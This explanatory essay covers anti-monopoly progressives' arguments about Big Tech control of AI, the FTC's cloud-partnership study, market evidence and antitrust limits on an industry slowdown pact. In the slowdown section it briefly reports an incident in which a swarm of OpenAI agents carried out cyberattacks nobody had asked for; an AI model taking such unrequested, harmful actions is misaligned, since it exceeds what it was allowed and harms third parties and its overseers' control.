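# Anti-monopoly progressives on Big Tech's power over AI: Warren, Khan and their allies

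## Who are the anti-monopoly progressives, and how do they think Big Tech could control AI?

Anti-monopoly progressives are people on the American left who believe concentrated corporate power endangers democracy as well as raising prices, and who want government to break it up or regulate it. They argue that a few large technology companies could take control of artificial intelligence (AI) through businesses they already dominate, such as renting data centers to AI companies. The best known are Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, and Lina Khan, who from June 2021 to January 2025 chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law.

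### The people and their quarrel with current antitrust

Antitrust law forbids monopolization, anticompetitive mergers and agreements that restrain competition. Since the late 1970s, American judges, following economists and lawyers of the "Chicago school", have applied it mainly by asking whether consumers would pay more. Warren and Khan think this question is too narrow. In *Reigniting Competition in the American Economy*, a June 2016 speech to the Open Markets program of the think tank New America, Warren (2016) said she loved markets and warned that competition in America was dying. A year later Khan, still a law student, published "Amazon's Antitrust Paradox", which Time later credited with making her the movement's leading thinker. She argued that Amazon had kept prices low while gaining power over the merchants and rivals who depended on it, and that a test based on prices could not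 detect this.

Warren still campaigns against monopolies in the Senate and urges fellow Democrats to confront the AI companies. Khan chaired Zohran Mamdani's transition team after his election as mayor of New York, and now directs the new Center for Law and the Economy at Columbia Law School with Lev Menand. Open Markets has become an independent institute with offices in Washington and Brussels, and in May 2026 it published a report opposing bailouts if the AI boom collapses. The American Economic Liberties Project, which Sarah Miller founded in 2020, campaigns in Washington for tougher antitrust enforcement. Miller was later Khan's chief of staff at the FTC and now advises the Columbia center. The group is small, and its members often cite one another.

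### From one layer of the stack to the next

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) divide the AI stack, the supply chain behind an AI product, into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. When they wrote, ChatGPT was an OpenAI application that used OpenAI's GPT model, which ran in Microsoft's data centers on chips designed by Nvidia and made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Microsoft was also a large investor in OpenAI. Google had its own chips, cloud, models and chatbot, which makes it the clearest example of vertical integration, where one company owns businesses at several layers of the same supply chain.

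Lina Khan gave the clearest statement of the progressives' argument to the economist Paul Krugman in July 2026 (*Lina Khan on AI and More*). It starts with a few firms coming to dominate one layer of the supply chain. Khan said this happens easily in digital markets because of network effects, in which a service becomes more useful as it gains users and so attracts even more. Narechania and Sitaraman describe a similar loop for AI models, in which the leading product collects the most data from its users and improves fastest. The dominant firms then enter other layers, where nothing about the economics requires a monopoly, and use their control of the first layer to win those too. Khan said that monopolies "export their control" up and down the supply chain in this way.

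Khan objects to a company controlling a bottleneck while competing with the firms that depend on it. She does not oppose all vertical integration, and told Krugman that it has benefits in many sectors. Her objection therefore applies to computing only if AI companies have few sellers to choose from. In a formal study of cloud partnerships, Khan's FTC examined how few there are.

Computing is the bottleneck Khan discusses most. While she was chair, people in the industry told the FTC that cloud providers, which rent out computing power, might be getting privileged access across the supply chain. Narechania and Sitaraman explain that a provider could charge its own AI business less than it charges a rival, which lawyers call a price squeeze, or serve its own business first when chips run short. A supplier can also give priority to a company it doesn't own, as TSMC did when it put Apple's orders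 ahead of other customers' during a chip shortage.

Anti-monopoly progressives also think Big Tech could control AI through distribution. Most people reach AI through a phone, a browser or a search engine, and Google and Apple control many of these. Khan said that Google had already raised its share of some AI markets by pushing its AI services through Chrome and Google Search. The Open Markets Institute has warned that without orders from regulators, Europeans with Android phones would have Google's Gemini as the only assistant built into the operating system. Even a rival with its own data centers would face this obstacle. It is less clear how large the obstacle is, since ChatGPT gained its first hundred million users without a phone, browser or search engine to promote it.

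Khan also sees a conflict of interest in selling computing. A cloud provider earns more when models use more computing, so she doubts it will work hard to make them efficient. Shaoul Sussman, who litigated cases for the FTC and is now a fellow at Khan's center, went further in the Financial Times' *AI poses a new antitrust problem*, writing that the cloud giants have "every incentive" to favor massive, inefficient models. This overstates the incentive. Google pays for the computing behind its own chatbot, so waste there reduces its profits. A provider that is short of chips can sell whatever capacity an efficient model frees, and cheaper models may attract enough new use to raise total demand. The conflict should be strongest where a provider has spare capacity and customers who cannot easily leave.

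### When would cutting off a rival pay?

Foreclosure means shutting out a rival by denying it something it needs to compete, or by charging it more. A company that owns a bottleneck will not always want to do this, because the rival is also a paying customer. The following example uses invented numbers, which do not come from the movement, to show what the decision depends on.

Suppose a cloud provider rents computing to a rival AI company and makes a margin of $40 on each of that company's customers. The provider also sells an AI product of its own, with a margin of $100 per customer. If it cuts the rival off, it loses the $40 on every one of the rival's customers and gains $100 on each one who switches to its own product. Foreclosure pays when

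(share of the rival's customers captured) × (own AI margin) > (cloud margin lost).

The provider profits from cutting the rival off only if more than 40% of the rival's customers switch. If 30% switch, the provider gains an average of $30 for each customer the rival had and loses $40. If 50% switch, it gains $50 and still loses $40.

If the provider owns a quarter of the rival, which had been earning $60 per customer, foreclosure also costs the provider its $15 share of those earnings. This raises its loss to $55 per customer, and foreclosure is then no longer profitable at a capture rate of 50%. The kind of investment that progressives distrust can therefore protect a startup from its supplier.

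The same stake also gives the provider less reason to cut its price or improve its product. Without the stake, each customer the provider won from the rival would be worth a net $60, which is the $100 margin less the $40 of cloud business the provider would lose when that customer left the rival. With the stake, each customer is worth only $45. The public may lose from this weaker competition even though nobody has been shut out.

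The example makes two important simplifications. It assumes that the rival cannot buy computing elsewhere; if it can, the provider gives up the $40 and gains almost no customers. It also treats foreclosure as all or nothing, but a real provider might raise the rival's price a little and keep most of the cloud revenue. That makes a price squeeze more tempting than a cutoff, and harder for outsiders to detect.

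### Does AI need giants?

The progressives also claim that concentration slows invention. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivaled American ones and had apparently needed far less computing. Days later, in the New York Times essay *Stop Worshiping the American Tech Giants*, Khan (2025) called DeepSeek "the canary in the coal mine." She wrote that a foreign firm had challenged American companies at low cost despite their cash, their data and a government ban on sales of advanced chips to China. She attributed this to a decade in which the American companies had protected their position by buying rivals and building barriers around their businesses.

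Khan cites Boeing as a warning. Officials in the 1990s saw it as a national champion, a company that a government favors because it represents the country against foreign competitors, and in 1997 they let it absorb McDonnell Douglas, its last American rival. Khan partly blames that merger for the decline in Boeing's culture and its later safety problems. She contrasts this with the antitrust cases against AT&T, IBM and Microsoft, which she thinks made room for Silicon Valley.

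Economists name the underlying dispute after Joseph Schumpeter and Kenneth Arrow. Schumpeter thought large firms with market power were well placed to innovate because they can pay for research and keep the rewards. Arrow pointed out that a monopolist gains less than a newcomer from inventing a product, because the product would partly replace profits the monopolist already earns. Khan told Krugman that the answer depends on the kind of innovation. She said monopolies are good at improving what already exists, while breakthroughs have come from outsiders.

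Khan's best AI example supports both Arrow and Schumpeter. Google's researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Khan wrote that Google then made little use of it until some of those researchers left for newer companies, which fits Arrow's view. But a dominant firm funded the breakthrough, as Schumpeter would have expected. Boeing is weaker evidence because it is a single case, and Khan conceded to Krugman that other changes inside the company had played a part.

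Critics almost immediately cited DeepSeek as evidence against her. A writer in City Journal objected that DeepSeek could not have succeeded if the American giants were as unassailable as she suggested. Jamison (2025), in *DeepSeek's Direct Challenge to Antitrust Orthodoxy*, likewise saw a competitor getting past barriers that the Biden administration had thought insurmountable. They are right that the barriers were lower than many people had supposed, but this does not show that an American startup, which must rent computing from the same giants it hopes to beat, could do what a company in China did.

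A harder objection for Khan is that work at the frontier of AI requires scale. According to *After the AI Crash* (2026), Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle expect to spend about $700 billion on capital investment in 2026. Very few other companies could raise such sums. A policy that weakens the biggest American spenders therefore looks likely to help China, at least to people who believe that whoever leads in AI will gain a military and economic advantage. Policy Circle's *US Big Tech's AI race is becoming a race for monopoly* rejects this reasoning but reports that the Trump administration has accepted much of it.

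Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, replied in a Brookings commentary that DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic were "disruptive startups, not national champions." OpenAI's rise only partly supports his reply. It shows what a startup can do, but OpenAI relied on Microsoft's computers and money to develop its models. Wheeler also later counted two of his three examples among the dominant builders of models. In May 2026, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, listed Anthropic and OpenAI beside Google and asked for rules to restrain all of them.

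Warren addressed the China argument in June 2026, when she spoke to Open Markets ten years after her first speech there. She said Big Tech would invoke national security to avoid enforcement, according to the text in *Warren Calls on Congress and Antitrust Enforcers to Take on Corporate Power* (2026), from her office. She answered that "competition is essential for innovation, and antitrust is essential to promote that competition." This restates Khan's position and does not explain the $700 billion.

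Her allies make stronger arguments. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that relying on one or two suppliers is itself a security risk because it creates single points of failure. Krugman worried that once the federal government had committed to a few favored companies, it might shut out a better foreign model or write contracts that favored those companies over a smaller firm. Khan agreed, and noted how eagerly the companies' chief executives had courted the White House.

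The more basic reply to the national-champion argument is that a company can have scale without integration. It can build enormous data centers and rent them to every AI developer on the same terms without owning a model. Defenders of the argument would then have to show that Amazon, Google and Microsoft would stop building at this pace if they could not also profit from their own AI products. Some slowdown seems likely, since part of the spending serves those products, but nobody knows how large it would be.

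### What the remedies would change

The progressives support suing companies that abuse their position, but they doubt that lawsuits will be enough. Narechania and Sitaraman describe how the Supreme Court has narrowed the relevant law. In a 2009 case, internet providers complained that AT&T charged them high wholesale prices for access to its lines while selling its own retail service cheaply. The Court ruled against them because AT&T had no antitrust duty to deal with them. A startup that accused its cloud provider of the same practice would face the same precedent.

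Antitrust enforcement is also slow. Sussman worked on the FTC's case over Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and recalls that the staff expected that even if they won, there might be no remedy until 2029, 17 years after the first purchase. The FTC lost at trial in 2025. In *Too little, too late*, published in September 2026, Baer and Wheeler argued more generally that enforcement after the fact cannot keep up with technology markets.

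Anti-monopoly progressives therefore prefer rules that apply in advance. Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy*, objects to pre-emptive action in a market that is still young and has drawn thousands of startups. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that regulators who wait until they understand an industry often find it too powerful to regulate. Acting early and waiting are both risky, and a remedy is safer if government can reverse it.

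Anti-monopoly progressives disagree about whether open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could make such rules unnecessary. At the FTC, Khan argued that developers should release enough information for smaller firms to build on their models. The Open Markets Institute's *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025) called fully transparent open-source AI "a vital check" on Big Tech.

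Narechania and Sitaraman are much more doubtful about open models. They write that "open" covers a wide range of terms, and that Meta's license for its Llama 3.1 model required the company's permission for products with more than 700 million users. A free model also still needs chips and a cloud. Large firms can use openness to their own advantage, as Google did when it gave away the Android operating system and became one of the two main companies in phone software. Narechania and Sitaraman expected open models to fall behind the integrated companies' models quickly. That forecast looks weaker now that the cost of American models has been driving some users to Chinese ones, as Krugman remarked in July 2026. Their point about chips and cloud services still holds, because anyone who runs a free model at scale must rent or buy the computing power.

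Structural separation, the strongest of the proposed rules, bars a company that dominates one layer from owning businesses that compete at another. Congress did this to the railroads in 1906, when it stopped them from carrying goods made by companies in which they had a stake. In a February 2024 speech, which her office released as *In Keynote Speech, Warren Urges Stronger Antitrust Enforcement* (2024), Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed blocking Google, Microsoft and Amazon from operating large language models. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) puts separation first in its blueprint for a federal law. In the example above, separation removes the $100. A cloud provider with no AI product gains nothing by cutting off an AI company and loses $40 on every customer, so regulators don't need to watch its prices for signs of a squeeze.

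Separating businesses gives up any benefits of integrating them, and the progressives disagree about combining chips and cloud computing. Narechania and Sitaraman would leave the two together for now, in case the combination proves useful. The Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2026) treats the combination as a problem, since Google and Amazon have little reason to offer their chips to competing clouds. Yet the newsletter also cites those chips, which two integrated companies produced, as proof that Nvidia's monopoly is not inevitable.

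A milder option, an equal-access rule, lets a company stay in both businesses but makes it serve all customers, including its own AI division, on the same terms. The $100 incentive remains, but the law forbids the company to act on it. Regulators must then check prices, speed and priority in a shortage, and startups must be willing to complain about a supplier they depend on. Narechania and Sitaraman rank the rule second to separation for that reason, but they would use both, because even a separated cloud provider could overcharge or refuse customers. *AI Neutrality* (2026) would extend the rule to companies that sell access to models, so that OpenAI, for example, could not favor its own applications over its customers'. Narechania and Sitaraman would also add a public cloud, which would give developers an alternative and so reduce the share of customers a company could capture through foreclosure.

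Limits on shared directors address the partnerships between Big Tech and AI companies. Khan told Krugman that the FTC had looked into interlocking directorates, where the same people help govern companies that should be competing, because outsiders couldn't tell how much control Microsoft, Google and Amazon gained by investing in AI companies. A stricter ban would stop an investor from taking part in a rival's strategic decisions or seeing its plans. But the investor would still share in the rival's profits, which gives it less reason to compete, and would keep any rights it holds by contract.

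Stricter merger review would prevent some combinations. Warren wants agencies to treat a purchase within the supply chain as seriously as the purchase of a direct competitor, and to block deals that would pass only because of the buyer's promises. The Open Markets Institute wants partnerships reviewed too. It complains that large companies have also absorbed startups' talent through "acqui-hires". In a reverse acqui-hire, a company hires a startup's key staff and licenses its technology without buying the startup. Sussman cites Nvidia's attempt to buy the chip designer Arm as evidence that review works. Nvidia abandoned the deal after the FTC sued, Arm stayed independent, and Google now uses Arm's technology in processors that compete with Nvidia's. But merger review does not apply to what a company builds itself, and Google built much of its position in chips and cloud computing that way.

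## What did Khan's FTC find, and does the AI market bear out the fear?

In January 2024 Khan's FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The agency used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It published its findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) on January 17, three days before Donald Trump returned to office. By then Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion.

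### What the partners agreed to

The cloud companies gained equity in the developers, some influence over them and, in more than one case, a share of their revenue. At least one contract let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of the developer's important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

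Some partnership terms limited what a developer could do outside the partnership. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Another term required one developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud as current and capable as those it sold directly, so it could not launch a model first on its own service or attract customers there with a better version.

Much of the investment came back to the investors as sales. Anthropic had reportedly promised to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's, more than Google had invested. FTC staff called this "circular spending" and thought it might reduce the investors' risk. One cloud company wrote that it could resell the computing power or use it internally if its partner defaulted. The developers received discounts, some much larger than the advertised ones, though staff did not know what discounts other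 big customers had negotiated in private.

The exchange of information looks more troubling, because all three investors were building AI models of their own. One could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends, which companies ordinarily guard closely from competitors. At least one planned to train its models on its partner's outputs, and one regarded its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive.

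### What FTC staff feared, and what they could show

Staff raised three concerns. Cloud companies might favor their partners when computing power or skilled engineers were scarce. Developers might find it too costly to change suppliers. And the cloud companies might use what they learned from their partners to compete with them.

There was some evidence for each. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve "a growing number of startups" that needed chips for short periods. Another document contained a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were hoarding chips. As for switching, OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019 and was apparently still moving its code 17 months later.

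None of this shows that a partnership harmed competition. A provider short of chips would also have turned startups away. Staff made no finding that anyone had broken the law, and wrote that judging the effect on competition would take evidence from companies outside the study. They also removed names and figures to protect trade secrets, so readers cannot tell whether the harshest terms came from one contract or several. Khan was less cautious in the FTC press release, saying that the partnerships "can create lock-in" and "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs", where her staff had mostly written "could" and "might".

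All five commissioners voted to publish the report. The two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, supported its account of the contracts but dissented from the chapter on competition concerns. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called that chapter speculation from a quick study of only five companies, and advised people to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism." Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared these objections but thought the study left no doubt that the three cloud companies were important to AI. She wanted future work to examine whether contracts between such companies might restrict users' speech.

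Ferguson was right that staff had not measured any effect, but "speculation" is too dismissive a word for a chapter that quotes the companies' own complaints about shortages. He also accepted the basic worry. Three days before Trump made him chair, he wrote that AI might be the greatest challenge yet to Big Tech's dominance, and that the FTC should make sure the incumbents did not control the innovators in order to weaken that challenge.

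### The partnerships since

Microsoft's hold on OpenAI has loosened. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, Microsoft ended up with about 27% of the company and gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. Malik (2026) reported in July, in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, that Microsoft had since also given up exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products.

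The business between Microsoft and OpenAI has nonetheless grown greatly. Microsoft's accounts show $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to Prior's *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (2026). According to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026), the next quarter brought in $10 billion, nearly 11% of Microsoft's revenue, and OpenAI has promised to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft has become dependent on OpenAI too. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, attributed about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI.

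Anthropic's position is easier to examine because it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company's agreements with Microsoft, Google and Amazon require minimum spending whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic can leave only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimums from an amended filing: $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft.

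| Partnership | Reported cloud commitment, January 2025 | Cloud commitment, late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | "Billions" | $250 billion in additional purchases |
| Amazon and Anthropic | At least $4 billion | At least $110.0 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | At least $3 billion | At least $121.3 billion |

Anthropic's minimum payments under the three contracts would come to roughly $35 billion a year if spread evenly over their terms. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $33 billion a year at that pace. Revenue is growing quickly, so the payments may soon be smaller relative to it, but the evidence for the staff's concern about switching is much stronger than it was in 2025.

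The same contracts make a supplier less likely to cut Anthropic off because, as Sean points out, suppliers are paid only as they deliver capacity. Withholding capacity could also free Anthropic from the contract. Amazon has a stake in Anthropic to protect as well, which Fortune (2026) put at roughly $74 billion, based on a valuation of Anthropic well below half its later one.

Amazon and Google have little formal control over Anthropic. Amazon agreed to limit its ownership to 12% and Google to 14.99%, though each can waive its own limit. The class of stock that Anthropic issues mainly to business partners carries almost no votes, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and a trust with no financial stake can elect most of the board.

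Any pressure would more likely come through financing. Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). It offers up to $15 billion more as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. Google offers up to $20 billion and can defer some of it if Anthropic misses revenue targets. This financing matters less since Anthropic went public on November 19, when investors bought about $81 billion of its shares, according to the Associated Press.

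### Hiring the staff and leaving the company

The 2025 study also mentioned deals in which cloud companies had hired the leaders of AI startups, and more of these reverse acqui-hires followed. In a February 2026 letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), Warren and fellow Democrats Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal asked the FTC and the Justice Department to examine three of them and to block or reverse any that broke antitrust law. Nvidia had agreed to pay $20 billion to license technology from Groq, a chip designer, and hired its founder. Meta had paid more than $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive. Google had spent $2.4 billion on a license from Windsurf, which makes coding software, and on hiring its founders and researchers.

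The senators called these deals "de facto mergers" that seemed designed to avoid the review an acquisition would face. They cited a federal rule that lets the agencies ignore a transaction's form if the companies chose that form to avoid notifying them.

The Nvidia deal is the most worrying of the three. Nvidia already dominated the market for chips that train AI models, and it absorbed the leaders of Groq, a potential rival that designed chips for running them. The Scale AI deal is harder to judge. Its largest customer, Google, left along with many others because they saw it as part of Meta. The industry lost a neutral supplier, but the customers evidently believed they could manage without it. Another startup, Cognition AI, bought what was left of Windsurf.

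The letter overstates its support from the FTC in one place. The senators wrote that the agency had warned in 2025 that "such partnerships" might lock in the dominance of large technology companies. But the words they quoted come from Khan's 2023 New York Times essay, where they were about the spread of AI in general, and FTC staff repeated them in their conclusion.

Ferguson had already announced in January 2026 that the FTC would review acqui-hires. The senators could also point to investigations of three earlier deals (Microsoft's with Inflection, Amazon's with Adept and Google's with Character.AI), but they cited no lawsuit.

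### The case against the fear

Jonathan Barnett thinks regulators have misread the partnerships. In his account, the cloud companies supply money and computing, the developers supply expertise, and both gain. Developers usually work with several cloud companies, so each company has less power to shut them out. Without the partnerships, he argues, fewer developers could afford to enter the market.

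The International Center for Law and Economics, a think tank skeptical of antitrust intervention, makes a similar case on its blog, Truth on the Market. *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* describes a market that has not tipped toward Big Tech. OpenAI leads among consumers, and Anthropic seems to have an edge among businesses. The post adds that regulators who discourage Big Tech companies from making deals with startups may protect today's leaders from some of their strongest competitors.

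Both sides have funders with a stake in the debate. Google has listed the center among the organizations it supports. The Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder, has funded both the Open Markets Institute and the American Economic Liberties Project. Both sides also cite their allies, and the center's post relies heavily on Barnett.

Barnett also cites the history of mobile phones, where Apple's iPhone and Google's Android quickly displaced Nokia and BlackBerry, which had once looked unbeatable. This shows that leaders can fall, but Apple and Google have controlled phone software ever since.

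### Models

Among companies that make models, the evidence strongly favors Barnett. Anthropic, founded in 2021, took in $16.3 billion in revenue in six months. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said its annualized revenue had passed $20 billion by the end of 2025. PitchBook (2026), which researches companies for investors, put the share of Anthropic's Claude Code in the business market for AI coding at 54%. Google, Microsoft and Amazon had far more money and computing power, but they have had to try to catch up with newcomers in this part of the market.

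A share of 54% is also a reminder that newcomers can become dominant. Chinese open-weight models make that harder. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap. If an American developer raised its prices sharply, other customers would have a reason to turn to Chinese models too. But Amazon sells access to Qwen and DeepSeek models through its cloud, so it can profit whichever developer's models customers choose.

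### Chips and cloud computing

The progressives have a stronger case on chips. Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* reports that as of 2023 only Nvidia designed the chip used in the most advanced models, only TSMC could manufacture it, and only the Dutch company ASML could build the machines TSMC needed. Design has since become more competitive. FTC staff wrote in 2025 that customers could use Google's AI chips only through Google's cloud, but Anthropic has since agreed to buy $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity that runs on those chips from Google and other providers. Manufacturing remains the main bottleneck in the supply chain, although nobody has shown that TSMC uses its position to take over AI.

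Cloud computing is concentrated, but no single company controls it. Slawson gives Amazon 32% of the market in 2023, Microsoft 23% and Google 10%. The agencies measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results, and their 2023 guidelines call a market highly concentrated if the total is above 1,800. These three companies contribute 1,653 (1,024 + 529 + 100). If no other company had more than 4%, the rest could add at most about 140, and the total would be just under 1,800. These figures are three years old and cover all cloud services. Far fewer companies can supply the huge clusters of chips that a leading AI developer needs.

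Anthropic has nevertheless found another supplier, SpaceXAI, with which it has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* credits Anthropic with deliberately spreading its computing among several companies. This is what Barnett would predict. But SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, so all four of Anthropic's main suppliers compete with it.

The SpaceXAI contracts also leave Anthropic more exposed than the others do. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which it expects in December 2026. After early 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. SpaceXAI, a direct rival, could then withdraw computing that costs more per year than Anthropic was earning in the first half of 2026. SpaceXAI would lose a lot of money by doing so and may well never consider it, but this is the closest thing in the current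 market to the threat Khan describes.

The 2009 AT&T ruling would not be the only obstacle to a lawsuit. Slawson explains that the court in the FTC's Facebook case would condemn a refusal to supply a rival only if its sole conceivable purpose was to hurt competition. A cloud company that needed the chips for its own model would have an obvious defense, even if they barely improved the model. The absence of successful lawsuits is therefore weak evidence that computing is open to all.

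### Distribution

Anthropic also increasingly relies on the cloud companies to reach customers. EconoTimes reported that the companies' online marketplaces produced 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Many businesses presumably buy there for convenience and could deal with Anthropic directly. Anthropic would find it harder to move them to direct sales under a contract like the one FTC staff described, which stopped a developer from offering better models on its own service.

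Two court rulings against Google are evidence against the complaint that leverage is only a theory. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, largely by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had unlawfully tied its advertising exchange to the software publishers use to sell ads. In the second case, Google used its strength in one layer of a market to win business in another. Khan expects the same pattern in AI, though neither judge found that Google had monopolized AI.

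In his September 2025 remedy ruling, Mehta declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, in part because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. But he barred Google from exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini assistant, and ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors, potentially including AI companies. Google can still pay to be the default. It appealed in January 2026. Barnett objects that the Justice Department had also wanted advance notice of every AI investment Google made. Mehta's rule on Gemini is narrower and easier to defend, since it stops Google from reusing a tactic he had already found illegal in search.

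## Should AI companies be allowed to agree to slow down?

Anti-monopoly progressives want more competition in AI, but competition can push companies to build dangerous systems before they know how to control them. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that the leading AI companies slow down together and asked for relief from antitrust law so they could discuss it. Khan and her allies objected that such an agreement could work as a cartel, in which competitors limit what they sell so they all earn more. These critics want government to enforce the law and set the rules.

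### Why no company wants to slow down alone

Suppose two AI companies must each choose whether to race or slow down. The payoffs here are invented. If both race, each gets 5. If both slow down, each gets 7, because they avoid costly accidents. If only one slows down, it gets 2 and its rival gets 10. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 5 instead of the 7 they would get if both slowed down. In 2019 the philosopher Amanda Askell and colleagues described AI safety as a collective-action problem of this kind.

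Shops in a price war face the same kind of payoffs. Each would earn more if all of them kept prices high, but each has a reason to undercut the others. Antitrust law deliberately bars them from agreeing to keep prices high because their customers benefit from the competition. So the fact that AI companies would all prefer an agreement to slow down proves little about whether the law should allow one. A regulator has to ask how the agreement would affect everyone else, who might get safer AI but would also wait longer for better products.

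There is some evidence that one company cannot slow the field by itself. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology, asked every AI company to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no company paused (Felstead, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026). In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, December 2026).

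### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, without hearing any justification, and these ordinarily include agreements among rivals to limit output. An agreement among AI companies to stop developing new models looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

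The law also covers agreements to hold back innovation. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers, which had presented their arrangement as a joint effort against smog, settled without a trial.

Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, shows that the legal risk of a slowdown depends heavily on its form. He considers a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which a developer would stop work on any model that failed a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers would then stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A binding contract among all of them could be illegal per se. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back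 its competitors' products. Firm commitments and ways of checking them make a pause credible, but they also prove to a court that the companies had an agreement.

Safety may not be a defense even under the rule of reason. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was unsafe. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI because a catastrophe would hurt many people who had no part in the deal. But a company that relied on that leniency and lost would have to pay three times the damages.

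### From Amodei's essay to the lawsuit

On September 12 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. And in an incident that summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in connection with the AI platform Hugging Face. Amodei proposed a plan with three steps:

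1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress.
3. Democratic governments would seek similar arrangements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei acknowledged that the second step raised legal problems. He wrote that the government would not need to join the companies' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations."

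OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis responded favorably the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Two days later, Altman said OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption. The next day, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not want to join such an agreement, which *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* (Hoffman, 2026) compared to the oil producers' cartel.

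On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* say the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would leave subscribers with less for their money. They want to represent subscribers nationwide and are asking for triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement.

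Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs rely on public statements rather than leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

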